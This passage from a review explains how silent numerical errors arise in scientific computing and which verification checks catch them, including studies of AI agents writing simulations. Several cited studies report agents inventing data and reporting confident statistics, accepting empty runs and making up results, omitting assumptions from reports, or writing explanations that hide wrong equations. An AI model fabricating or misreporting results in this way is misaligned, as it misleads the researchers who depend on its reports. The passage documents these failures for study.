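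**Numbers as text.** Printing numbers with too few digits can distort later calculations. Chemists, for example, compare two arrangements of a molecule by subtracting their total energies, which are large and nearly equal. If the energies are −76.026765 and −76.026143, the difference is 0.000622. If a program prints only four decimals, the difference becomes 0.0007, about 13 percent too large. Long identifiers can also change. Many programs read every number in a tool call into the 64-bit floating-point format, which turns 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992, and that may identify a different record.

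### Data conventions

A data file can contain correct numbers that make sense only if the reader knows a convention. One example was the weather station's code for missing data, 9999.9. Such codes are harder to notice in larger datasets. If a single −9999, another common code, gets into a year of 8,760 hourly temperatures with a mean of 15 °C, the mean drops to 13.9 °C. That is still a believable annual temperature, though the shift is about as large as a century of global warming. The standard deviation would reveal the error, because it rises to over 100 °C, but a program that reports only the mean won't show it.

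To save space, many files store measurements as small whole numbers. To recover the real value, a program must multiply the stored number by a scale factor and add an offset. Leaving out both often gives absurd values, but not always. The US Geological Survey distributes Landsat satellite images this way, with a factor of 0.0000275 and an offset of −0.2. Researchers use these images to calculate a vegetation index, which is the difference between near-infrared and red reflectance divided by their sum. Suppose the stored values for one spot are 18,000 and 10,000:

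| | Near-infrared | Red | Vegetation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored numbers | 18,000 | 10,000 | 0.29 |
| Real reflectances | 0.295 | 0.075 | 0.59 |

The scale factor cancels out in the division, but the offset doesn't. A program that ignores both therefore reports dense vegetation as sparse, and the index is still well within its normal range.

People usually give latitude before longitude, but the common file format GeoJSON puts longitude first. Venice is at 45.4 degrees north and 12.3 degrees east. Swapping these numbers gives a point in the Gulf of Aden, where a climate dataset will still return a valid temperature. A range check would miss this mistake, but would catch it for Tokyo, whose longitude of about 140 is too large to be a latitude.

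Climate files often store dates as the number of days since a starting date, and some climate models have no leap years. In such a model, 36,500 days after 1 January 1950 is 1 January 2050, but a program that assumes the ordinary calendar gets 7 December 2049. Other models use twelve 30-day months, and the same program would misdate their output by more than a year after a century. The wrong dates are still valid dates, so the program raises no error.

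Functions with the same name can also divide by different numbers. To calculate a standard deviation, NumPy divides by the number of values, n, while pandas divides by n − 1. For five measurements, the pandas result is 12 percent larger. Frequency analysis programs also differ in what they divide by. With NumPy's default settings, a wave of height 1 sampled 1,000 times can produce a peak of 500, because NumPy adds up the samples without dividing by their number.

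### Time steps, meshes and solver tolerances

A computer can't solve most equations of physics exactly. It divides space into cells and time into steps, and calculates how each cell changes from one step to the next. This is called discretisation, and the result approaches the true solution only if the cells and steps are small enough.

For anything that moves through the cells, the best-known limit is the CFL condition, named after the mathematicians Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy. In its simplest form, it is

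C = uΔt / Δx ≤ 1

where u is the speed, Δt the time step and Δx the width of a cell. C is called the Courant number, and it is the number of cells that the material crosses in one step. For example, take smoke in a wind of 20 metres per second, with cells 1,000 metres wide. At a step of 50 seconds, the smoke crosses exactly one cell. At 60 seconds it crosses 1.2 cells, which breaks the condition.

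An explicit scheme calculates each new value directly from old values nearby. A simple one uses only the cell itself and its upwind neighbour. If the smoke crosses more than one cell per step, some of it should come from a cell that the formula doesn't use. Small errors then grow, and the fastest-growing error alternates in sign from cell to cell. Each step multiplies it by 1 − 2C, where C is the number of cells the smoke crosses per step, so the factor is −1.4 for C = 1.2. A rounding error of one part in 10¹⁶ reaches about 4 percent of the solution after 100 steps and nearly a million times its size after 150. The numbers soon overflow or become absurd, which makes the failure easy to notice. If the run ends early enough, though, the error may still be too small to see.

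An implicit scheme solves for all the new values together, so a new value can depend on cells much farther away. The simple implicit version of the same scheme never lets errors grow at any step length, including steps far too long to be accurate. Suppose the smoke forms waves 20 kilometres long and the step is 500 seconds, so C = 10. In one step, the waves should move 10 kilometres and keep their height, but in the implicit calculation they move 3.6 kilometres and lose 71 percent of their height. The result is smooth and contains the right total amount of smoke, so it passes a mass-balance check.

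The CFL condition is therefore a stability test for explicit schemes. Meeting it does not guarantee accuracy, and some explicit schemes are unstable even when they meet it. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* describes an invented scenario in which a reactor simulation breaks the condition and the predicted stress is wrong by a factor of three, while the temperatures look smooth. The paper supports this scenario with models' low scores on a coding benchmark, which do not specifically measure how models handle time steps.

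A mesh that is too coarse can miss a narrow peak or flatten it. Other errors remain however fine the mesh is. In standard elasticity theory, the stress at a perfectly sharp inner corner is infinite. Every mesh gives a finite value there, and finer meshes give larger ones, so a single value depends on the cell size and can't be used to judge the strength of the part.

Many solvers repeatedly improve an estimate and stop when it changes by less than a set tolerance. A small change doesn't always mean a small error. If each round removes only a thousandth of the remaining error, the error is about 1,000 times as large as the latest change, so a solver that stops at a change of 0.0001 reports convergence with an error of about 0.1.

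### Wrong equations and options

Even an accurate solver can solve the wrong problem. A metal rod held at 100 degrees at one end and 20 at the other should settle at 60 halfway along. But if the input file leaves out the condition at the cold end, many programs treat that end as insulated, and the whole rod settles at 100. The calculation still converges to a smooth temperature profile.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies such errors in MOOSE, a widely used simulation platform. A MOOSE input file lists building blocks, each of which adds a term to the equations. The program checks that each block is valid but can't check whether the blocks together describe what the user wanted. If a boundary has no block, its term is zero, which means nothing flows through it. Of the model-written input files that ran, 41 to 60 percent differed from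 the expert's version of the problem.

The form of an equation can also cause silent errors. Suppose a hot gas carries a pollutant along a duct, cools, and slows from 2 metres per second to 1. The gas becomes twice as dense, so the pollutant per cubic metre should double. One common form of the transport equation leaves out the effect of the changing speed, so the concentration stays constant and half of the pollutant disappears, as if a chemical reaction had used it up. *False Summit and Silent Drift* found such false depletion in simulations that a language model had helped to write. The model also produced physical explanations that hid the wrong equations.

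When an agent leaves a setting unspecified, the simulation program may fill in a default that changes the result without causing an error. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026), an agent built a simulation of water pushing oil through underground rock and kept a log of its assumptions. It did not specify how the fluids respond to pressure, so the program used its default and treated them as compressible. The agent did not record this in its log or in the technical report it wrote afterwards. A second agent rebuilt the simulation from that report and chose incompressible fluids. In the second version, water sank quickly and ran along the bottom of the reservoir, while in the original it spread in an irregular pattern. Both runs passed the program's checks on mass and convergence.

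In the same experiment, the two agents used the same random seed, a number that makes a program repeat the same sequence of random values. They still produced different rocks, because one assigned the values layer by layer and the other cell by cell. This made little difference because the values in neighbouring cells were unrelated, but in rock with connected channels it could change where the water goes.

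In one test in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, generated code assumed a medical scanner had taken its images over 360 degrees when it had covered only 180. The reconstructed picture had double edges and streaks, but software measuring organ size from it could still return a number.

### How language models split and encode numbers

Software cuts text into pieces called tokens, so a language model receives a number as one or more tokens rather than as a quantity. The model works with a long list of internal values for each token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every group of one, two or three digits, and the software grouped digits from the left. It split 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0. Adding commas changed the groups to 8, 302 and 080, which matches the way people line up numbers for addition.

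*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) tested whether the way numbers are split into tokens affects arithmetic. Adding commas, which group digits from the right, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6 to 97.8 percent. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well in the same positions. Separators that grouped digits from the left did not help, so the improvement did not come merely from having more tokens. With digits grouped from the left, the model got only about 8 percent of additions right when the sum was longer than the numbers being added. Its wrong answers nearly always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, so they were less than one percent off.

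This is good evidence of a mechanism, but for models from 2023, and the gap was already smaller in GPT-4. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a later model, also groups digits from the left, so a token's place value depends on the number's length. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that the choice of tokens determined which internal patterns appeared in models trained from scratch on addition.

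The evidence is weaker on why models make a well-known mistake, claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes this to tokenization, since 9.11 ends in the token 11 and 9.9 ends in the token 9, but doesn't test the explanation. Another possible cause is that 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software versions and chapter numbers, which are common in training text.

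Researchers have also studied how models represent numbers internally. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, a model like this is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831. They then used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's internal values to test whether a given piece of information can be read from them. Probes could read all the digits of a number about 91 percent of the time, but a probe for the whole value succeeded less than one percent of the time.

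To test whether the model uses these digits, Levy and Geva changed the internal code for one digit, so that 375 should become 325. The output changed exactly as intended in only 10 to 15 percent of cases and came close in about half. The digit code therefore affects the output, but it is probably not the only code the model uses.

Models can also encode which of two numbers is larger and still answer incorrectly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked small models to compare pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, where one number is in scientific notation. A probe could read the right answer from the models' internal values more than 90 percent of the time, but the models themselves answered correctly only 50 to 70 percent of the time.

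These findings may be compatible, because a model can encode a number in more than one way. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found traces of both a number's digits and its size on a logarithmic scale, and the traces of size were stronger. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave-like codes in six models, and *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) argues that earlier probes made the codes look less precise than they are. How a model turns any of these codes into a particular wrong answer is still largely unknown.

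Newer models still sometimes get a single digit wrong. In the counting task of *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors on long lists when it answered in ordinary digits, and 32 of these answers were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was nearly always right. None of the other six models made this kind of error, but they counted shorter lists.

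### Miscopied, invented and misplaced numbers

**Copying.** A program copies a number by copying its bits, but a language model has to generate it again token by token. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 openly available models copied long decimals into Python code. Several models managed 100 numbers, but no run with 300 or 500 was complete. Code with missing numbers still runs and prints a sum. The test counted missing and altered numbers as the same failure, and some outputs may have hit a length limit, so the results are better evidence that models omit numbers than that they change digits.

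*DiploMat* (2026), a test with handwritten sums, provides clearer evidence of altered digits. It placed the same image of a digit in different sums. All ten vision-language models were more likely to misread the digit as another one when that other digit would make the sum correct. Conventional handwriting-recognition programs showed almost no such effect. Sometimes a model read the digit correctly by itself but incorrectly in the equation, within the same reply. Preventing one model from using the other numbers in the sum removed most of the effect. A model that reads laboratory notes this way could transcribe a faulty "17 + 25 = 43" as "17 + 25 = 42" and remove the evidence of the mistake.

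A model can also copy the wrong number from its own working. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) found that very small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, often repeated a wrong number that researchers had inserted just before the final answer, mainly when the surrounding words presented it as an answer. This doesn't show that large models do the same.

**Filling gaps.** When a value is missing, an agent may use a typical one. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed values from descriptions of underground simulations and gave the agent a tool for asking a supervisor. The agent used the tool in only 2 of 64 trials. Instead, it read hundreds of example files and copied values from similar problems. The simulation accepts a rock permeability copied from an example because it is physically reasonable, even if the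 user's rock is quite different. Copying isn't always a mistake, since experts use standard values too, and in one task 15 of the 26 missing values did appear in other examples. The danger is that the user doesn't learn which values came from the request.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a worse case. An agent was combining results from several animal studies, but one study's tables were images that its tool could not read, and the tool returned a refusal to estimate the numbers. The agent then assumed a typical weight gain of about 2,800 grams, worked out the other values from fragments of text, and reported effects with confidence intervals and a p-value of 0.047. No measurement supported the precision of those intervals. The paper treats this as a borderline case of fabrication because some of the inputs were real and the agent called the step a "reconstruction".

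Some evidence helps explain why models choose typical values. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), models predicted numbers from a few examples, and meaningful variable names pulled the predictions towards what the names suggested. The pull weakened as more examples contradicted it. Four of the five models combined prior knowledge with data much as a statistician would. *Benford's Curse* (2025) proposes that models also favour some digits because those digits are more common in training text. No one has shown that either explanation accounts for the values that agents invent in real work.

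**Reporting.** Finally, a reported number may not come from the calculation the report describes. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had people trace 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the closest match was a configuration setting. Checking only that a number appears in the files therefore misses most of these errors. The rest were not in the files, but the agent may have computed some of them without saving them.

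A program can run to the end without an error and produce no data. *PRBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce physics papers, reports that agents usually accepted such runs as valid and at worst made up the results.

An invented number is hardest to notice when it is the same in every file. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) planted wrong numbers in small scientific projects and had a language model audit them. The model found all 49 errors that made the log, the results file and the report disagree, but none of the 25 where all three contained the same wrong number.

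## Established checks on scientific computation and their blind spots

Finding a number that is wrong in every file requires checking it against something outside the files, such as a law of physics, a finer calculation or a problem with a known answer. Scientists and engineers developed these checks for programs that people wrote, and each misses some errors.

*Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) divides verification into two tasks. Code verification looks for mistakes in the program, and developers generally do it once for each set of options. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in one particular run, so users have to repeat it whenever a run differs much from earlier ones. A simulation can pass both checks even if the user described the wrong problem.

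### Dimension checks and unit checks

Impulse has dimensions of mass times length divided by time, whether the unit is the pound-force second or the newton-second. A program that compared only dimensions would therefore have accepted the thruster file that led to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter.

A program that tracks units would have multiplied each impulse by 4.45 or rejected it, if the file labelled the numbers as pound-force seconds. If the label had said newton-seconds, as the written specification required, the same numbers would have passed the unit check, because software can't check a label against what was measured.

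Pint, a Python library, attaches a unit to each number and carries it through the arithmetic. Pint's *Wrapping and checking functions* describes two ways to protect an existing function, with the example of a function that takes a pendulum's length in metres and returns its period. With "wraps", Pint converts the input first, so 100 centimetres becomes 1 metre and the period comes out at 2.006 seconds. With "check", Pint only verifies that the input is a length. If the function then drops the unit, it treats 100 centimetres as 100 metres and returns a period of about 20 seconds.

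By default, "wraps" rejects a number that has no unit. If a programmer turns this strict mode off, Pint treats a bare number as already being in the right unit. This is convenient for code that mixes old and new functions, but a number in the wrong unit can again go undetected.

The programming language F# checks units when the compiler translates the program, before anything runs. If a programmer declares one number in square metres and another in seconds, the compiler reports an error when the code tries to add them. It also treats feet and metres as different units. But the programmer has to supply the conversion factor, and the compiler will accept 0.3408 metres per foot as readily as the correct 0.3048. According to F#'s *Units of Measure*, the compiler then erases all the units, so the program runs without them. A number that arrives later from a file or a tool call gets whatever unit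 the programmer declared for it.

Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#* argues that unit annotations, and tools to check them, would in all likelihood have prevented the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter. Annotations could have caught the error in the contractor's program if someone had labelled the thruster data as pound-force seconds and the output as newton-seconds, because the compiler would then have refused to store one as the other. They would have helped much less in the navigators' program, which read plain numbers from a file.

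Unit checks cannot catch mistakes that involve no units, such as using the wrong logarithm. They also miss the error when a program confuses a gas's fraction by mass with its fraction by volume, since both are pure numbers, or torque with energy, since both have units of newtons times metres.

*Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) lists seven packages that handle units in Python alone. But scientists have not adopted unit checking widely, according to *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (2020), which suggests that the work of labelling old code is one reason. The scientific Fortran programs its team studied had about one variable declaration for every ten lines of code, so a large program may need thousands of labels. The team built a tool that works out many units from the equations. For example, if the code divides a length in metres by a time in seconds,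 the result must be in metres per second. The tool reduced the labelling by about 80 percent on a set of small programs.

### Metadata rules for data files

The CF Conventions apply similar checks to climate and weather files. *CF Conformance Requirements and Recommendations 1.13* requires a file to give a unit for every dimensional quantity. If the file uses a standard name for the quantity, the unit must be physically equivalent to the official one for that name. Pressure can therefore be in hectopascals when the official unit is the pascal, but not in kelvin. A file that stores a pressure of 1013 hPa as 1013 and labels it "Pa" still passes these checks, although the value is too small by a factor of 100.

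The conventions also recommend that a file with temperatures state whether they are points on a scale or differences, because the two convert differently between units. A file may declare the actual range of its data. This range must match the smallest and largest values after the reader applies the scale factor and offset and excludes missing data. Comparing a program's own minimum and maximum with the declared range would immediately reveal a forgotten offset or a −9999 missing-data marker treated as a real value.

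A missing label can be as misleading as a wrong one. NASA warns in its guidance for Earth science data that a variable with no unit is assumed to be unitless. In a separate recommendation, NASA notes that many datasets include a scale factor and an offset for uncompressed numbers. These are harmless if the factor is 1 and the offset is 0, but with any other values, a program that follows the rules will alter numbers that were already correct.

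Published data can break even simple rules. LLNL's *CMIP5 Data Issues* logs problems in a large international collection of climate simulations. In March 2012 it recorded that one Japanese model's files for several ocean variables used different units from those the project had specified. A Russian model often had cloud cover above 100 percent, and corrected files appeared ten months later. In a European model, the map of sea surface temperature for January 2005 was identical to the map for July. A range check would catch the impossible cloud cover but not the identical maps, because each temperature in them is plausible. Comparing the January and July maps would reveal the error.

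### Convergence tests

A simulation can have correct labels and still use too coarse a mesh. To check for this, a user runs the same simulation on several meshes and compares the results. If the solver works properly, the error should shrink in proportion to hᵖ, where h is the cell width and p is the order of accuracy. With p = 2, halving the cell width divides the error by four.

The user doesn't know the error, but can get p from three results. Let f₁ be the result on the finest mesh, f₂ on the next and f₃ on the coarsest, with cells r times as wide each time. If each result equals the exact value plus a constant times hᵖ, the exact value drops out when one result is subtracted from another, and the ratio of the two differences is rᵖ. Therefore

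p = ln((f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)) / ln r

Suppose the three results are 1.160, 1.040 and 1.010 with r = 2. The differences are 0.120 and 0.030 and their ratio is 4, so p = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. If the solver's method is second-order in theory, this is what it should give. The same assumption predicts the result for infinitely small cells, a step known as Richardson extrapolation:

f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (rᵖ − 1) = 1.010 − 0.030 / 3 = 1.000

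So the finest mesh is off by about one percent. Engineers often report this error as a grid convergence index, which is the estimated relative error times a safety factor. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a guide from a US government partnership for flow simulation, recommends a safety factor of 1.25 when using three meshes and 3 when using two. In this example, the index is 1.2 percent.

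Real cases match the theory less closely. In the guide's example of a supersonic engine inlet, the fraction of the air's pressure that remains after passing through is 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 on three meshes. The observed order is 1.79, below the theoretical 2, probably because of shock waves, stretched cells and the turbulence model, among other things. The extrapolated value is 0.9713, with an error band of about 0.1 percent.

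Suppose a user enters a load 1,000 times too large in a linear problem, where the result is proportional to the load. The three results become 1,160, 1,040 and 1,010. The differences are 120 and 30, so the ratio is still 4 and the order is still 2. The extrapolated value is 1,000, and the error band is still 1.2 percent because it is relative. A report of this study would look excellent despite the wrong load. The test shows that the results approach a limit, but the NPARC Alliance warns that this limit can differ from the true physical solution.

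Users can also do the test badly. Many refine the mesh once, see little change and stop. In the example above, reducing the cell width from 1.1 to 1 changes the result from 1.0121 to 1.0100, or about 0.2 percent, although the remaining error is 1 percent. The formula corrects for the small refinement by including r, but a user who only notes that the result "barely changed" makes no such correction. If all three meshes are too coarse to resolve a narrow peak, their results may agree and still miss the peak entirely.

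The solver must also converge on each mesh. Roy advises keeping both rounding error and the error from stopping an iterative solver early at least 100 times smaller than the mesh error. To judge the error from stopping early, he recommends checking how closely the current values satisfy the solver's equations, rather than how much they changed in the last iteration.

Specialists disagree about how well their field applies these tests. Salas argues in *Some Observations on Grid Convergence* that current practice is flawed, particularly for the flow around aircraft. One difficulty is that engineers usually test a single number, such as lift, which they get by adding up pressures over a surface. The summing introduces its own error. Salas and Atkins show in *On Problems Associated with Grid Convergence of Functionals* that this error can interact with the error in the pressures and produce a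 wrong value for p.

### Manufactured solutions

A convergence test can't reveal that a program converges to the wrong answer unless the test problem has a known solution. Textbook solutions are mostly for simple cases that leave parts of the program untested. Roy gives the example of flow between two plates, one of which is moving. The speed changes linearly from one plate to the other, which makes the friction term in the equation exactly zero, so a program with a mistake in that term can still get the right answer.

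The method of manufactured solutions works backwards. The tester picks the solution first and then works out which problem it solves. Take a heated rod of length 1, insulated at the left end (x = 0) and held at temperature 0 at the right end (x = 1). In suitable units, its steady temperature u satisfies

−u″ = s

where u″ is the second derivative of u and s is the heat supplied at each point.

1. Choose a smooth solution that fits the two ends, such as u = cos(πx/2). Its slope is zero at the left end, so no heat flows out there, and its value is zero at the right end.
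2. Put it into the equation. This gives s = (π²/4) cos(πx/2), so a rod heated in exactly this pattern has exactly the chosen temperature.
3. Give the program this s and run it on several meshes.
4. Compare each result with the chosen solution and calculate the order. Because the exact answer is known, two meshes are enough, and p is the logarithm of the ratio of the two errors divided by ln r.

Here are the errors at the insulated end, where the correct temperature is 1, for three versions of a standard second-order program:

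| Number of cells | Correct program | Insulated end treated too crudely | Heat conduction halved by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0130 | 0.295 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 0.0032 | 0.151 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 0.0008 | 0.076 | 1.00 |
| Observed order | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second program sets the temperatures of the first two points equal, which looks like a reasonable way to describe an insulated end. Its error shrinks as the mesh gets finer, so it passes a test that only checks whether the results converge to the right answer. The mistake shows up in the order of accuracy, which is the rate at which the error shrinks. This is why Roy ranks the order test as the strictest, above checking that the error shrinks, above measuring the error on one mesh, and far above asking an expert whether the output looks right.

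The third program is worse, because its temperatures are twice what they should be. The three-mesh formula uses only the program's own results, so it still gives an order of 2 and an extrapolated value of 2.00, and the convergence study looks perfect. The error shows up only when the results are compared with the known solution.

The chosen solution doesn't have to be realistic, since the test concerns only the mathematics, but Roache, in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, asks that it be complex enough to test the whole program. The cosine above isn't, because it is zero at the right end. A program that ignored the user's setting for that end and always held it at zero would still pass. A solution with a nonzero value there would expose the error.

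In *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), Salari and Knupp ran a blind test of the method on programs with deliberate mistakes. They concluded that it can find any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. It can't expose some other mistakes, such as one that makes the program slow but leaves the solution unchanged. The program must also accept an arbitrary source term, and each option that changes the equations needs a new source term. In 2004 Roy described solutions with sudden jumps, such as shock waves, as an open research problem for the method.

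Developers of large simulation programs routinely use the method of manufactured solutions alongside simpler tests. *Eilmer* (2022), which describes a program for flow at many times the speed of sound, combines tests of single functions with exact and manufactured solutions. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016) applies the method to plasma simulation. Sandia still publishes manuals of such tests, including *Aria Verification 5 30* (2026). The engineering association NAFEMS points out that users of a commercial program can measure its order of accuracy without the source code, using a problem with an exact solution.

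These tests all check the program, so they won't detect the error if a user later runs it with the wrong load, the wrong material or a missing boundary condition.

### Conservation balances and limiting cases

Some checks apply to the actual run. Mass, energy and electric charge are conserved, so the amount in a region at the end must equal the amount at the start, plus what entered, minus what left. Checking this balance would expose the false loss of pollutant in the cooling duct described earlier, because only half as much comes out as goes in and no reaction accounts for the rest.

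But many solvers are built so that the totals balance. They calculate the flow through the wall between two cells once, subtract it from one cell and add it to the other, so the total is right even if the flow is badly wrong. This is how the smoke in the earlier example could lose most of its wave height and keep its mass. A balance check also can't detect that the wrong amount went in, as happened when Taverniers and colleagues requested a carbon dioxide injection.

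A check's tolerance also has to be chosen carefully. *Chain of Unit-Physics* (Sharma and Raman, 2025) turns physical laws into tests for model-generated combustion code. One test requires the mass fractions of all the chemicals in a gas to add up to 1 within 10⁻¹⁶. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the closest other number to 1 is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ away, so taken literally, the test accepts only a sum of exactly 1, and ordinary rounding can make a correct program fail. But a program that rescales its fractions to add up to 1 after every step will nearly always come close, even if its chemistry is wrong.

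To check a limiting case, the tester sets an input to an extreme value where the answer is obvious. With no wind, smoke should not drift. A rod held at 100 degrees at both ends, with no other heating, should settle at 100 throughout.

Testing a program against a limiting case can't detect an error that disappears in that limit. For example, the usual formula for a pendulum's period is accurate only for small swings. When the pendulum swings 60 degrees to each side, the true period is about 7 percent longer than the formula gives. A program that wrongly uses this formula for every swing would still pass a test with a swing of one degree.

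### Metamorphic tests

The correct output is usually not obvious for the case a researcher cares about. A metamorphic test can check the program without it. The tester runs the program twice, changing the input for the second run in a way whose effect on the output is known, and checks that the output changes accordingly.

When a sealed gas is heated from 20 to 40 °C, a program that wrongly divides the Celsius temperatures reports that the pressure doubles. If a tester enters the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, as 68 and 104, the program reports a rise of 53 percent. The two answers should match because the heating is the same, so the mismatch reveals an error even to a tester who doesn't know that the correct rise is 7 percent.

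This approach suits data handling. Adding a day with missing data to a weather file should not change the mean pressure. If the mean jumps, the program has treated 9999.9, the code for a missing value, as a measurement. Reordering the days should not change the mean either, but that test would miss the mistake because the mean is the same in any order, even when some of the values are wrong.

This kind of check catches an error only if the error breaks the chosen relation. In a linear problem, doubling the load should double the stress, but it will do so even if the original load was 1,000 times too large. The Fahrenheit test works because Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points. A ratio would not reveal a mix-up between metres and feet, because both start at zero and the ratio is the same in either unit.

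### Independent programs and measurements

Comparing a program's results with those of a second program that solves the same problem in a different way can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to test for. In a 1994 study, Hatton and Roberts compared nine commercial seismic data processing packages that different companies had written to do the same calculations. Given the same input and settings, the disagreement between their results grew by roughly one percent for every 4,000 lines of code.

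Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of error. Roy warns that comparing a program with an unverified one can't verify either, and that new programs often borrow methods from old ones, including their mistakes. Programmers working separately also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers wrote programs from one specification. Some of the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

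Agreement between programs is more convincing when each has first passed its own convergence test. Diskin, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Grid Convergence for Turbulent Flows*, ran three established flow programs, two from NASA and one from Germany's aerospace centre, on successively finer meshes. For a standard wing section, the results appeared to converge to the same values. All three programs used the same simplified model of turbulence, so their agreement can't show how well that model describes real air.

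Programmers also use regression testing, which compares a program's results with those of earlier versions. This finds accidental changes but misses any mistake that was there from the start.

Only measurements can show whether the equations describe the real system. Each comparison has its own uncertainty, and a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) combines the main sources in one formula:

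u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The three terms are the uncertainties from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measured data. Suppose a simulation gives 1.01 and an experiment 0.98, with uncertainties of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, in that order. The combined uncertainty is about 0.037, which is larger than the difference of 0.03, so an engineer may say the two results agree. But the model's own error could be anywhere between −0.007 and 0.067. Greater uncertainty in the inputs or the data makes this test easier to pass.

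Two errors can also cancel. A mesh that is too coarse may lower a stress that a wrong material property raised, so the result matches the experiment until someone refines the mesh. If the modeller adjusted a parameter to fit the measurements, agreement with them proves little. If someone entered the experimenters' figures into the simulation in the wrong unit, the comparison may repeat the mistake, as the second fuel check in Ottawa did.

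### Standards, use and detection rates

Professional bodies have turned these checks into standards. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published a guide for flow simulation in 1998. ASME published V&V 10 for solid mechanics in 2006, V&V 20 for fluid flow and heat transfer in 2009, and V&V 40 for medical devices in 2018. V&V 20 contains the formula above, and V&V 40 ties the amount of evidence to the risk of a wrong decision. NASA-STD-7009, first issued in 2008, requires people who present simulation results for important decisions to report how credible the results are. The standards prescribe what to examine and document but leave much of the judgement about what is good enough to the people responsible.

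Few figures exist on how often scientists run these checks or how many faults each one finds. One way to measure detection is to put faults into a program deliberately and count how many the tests find. *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software* does this and emphasises the tolerance, which is the largest difference from the expected output that the tester will accept. A test detects a mistake only if the output is off by more than the tolerance, so the share of mistakes found depends on the tolerance as well as on the tests. The rod program with the crude insulated end is 8 percent off on 16 cells, so a tester who allows 10 percent will accept it. But a very small tolerance flags the ordinary error of a coarse mesh as a fault.

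Combining checks helps because one check can catch failures that another misses. In *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, checks before the run, including ones on dimensions and stability, caught 48 of 56 silent failures. Checks on conservation, symmetry and physical limits after the run caught 6 of the remaining 8. The paper's only author works for the company that develops the system.

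### Which checks catch which errors

In this table, "yes" means the check normally exposes the error if someone does it properly. "Maybe" means the outcome depends on the size of the error or the choice of test. An independent program can expose a miscopied value only if its author takes the value from the original source instead of reusing the same input file.

| Error | Unit check | Convergence test | Manufactured solution | Conservation balance | Limiting case or metamorphic test | Independent program | Measurement |
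|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit, correct label | Yes | No | No | No | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Wrong unit, wrong label | No | No | No | No | No | No | Maybe |
| Missing-data code read as a value | No | No | No | No | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Rounding, cancellation or overflow | No | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Mesh or time step too coarse | No | Yes | No | No | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
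| Coding mistake that changes the order of accuracy | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Wrong equation or boundary condition | Maybe | No | No | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Miscopied or invented value of normal size | No | No | No | No | No | Maybe | Maybe |

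## Tests of how models read, convert and carry numbers

Few established checks catch a number that a model has miscopied or converted wrongly, so it matters how often models make such mistakes. Researchers have measured this with small tests that separate number handling from the rest of a scientific task. Typically, they give a model a question with a known answer and vary how the question presents the numbers.

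### The same quantity in different forms

A volume of 1.5 litres can also be written as 3/2 litres or 1,500 millilitres. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* tests whether models give the right answer whichever form the question uses. A program generated 3,600 short word problems from six templates, each with an exact answer. It then produced 1,000 rewritten problems for each of five forms: fractions, percentages, number words, scientific notation and a smaller unit. The question always asked for the answer in the original unit. With the originals, there were 8,600 prompts.

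The test covered five openly available systems, two of which were the same model at different levels of compression. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The third column counts a problem only if the system got every version of it right.

| System | Original form | Every form | Fractions | Scientific notation | Smaller unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3 | 96.3 | 91.5 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
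| Qwen3.5-9B, more compressed | 99.5 | 94.2 | 92.8 | 90.2 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, less compressed | 99.5 | 93.5 | 91.0 | 88.6 | 99.9 |
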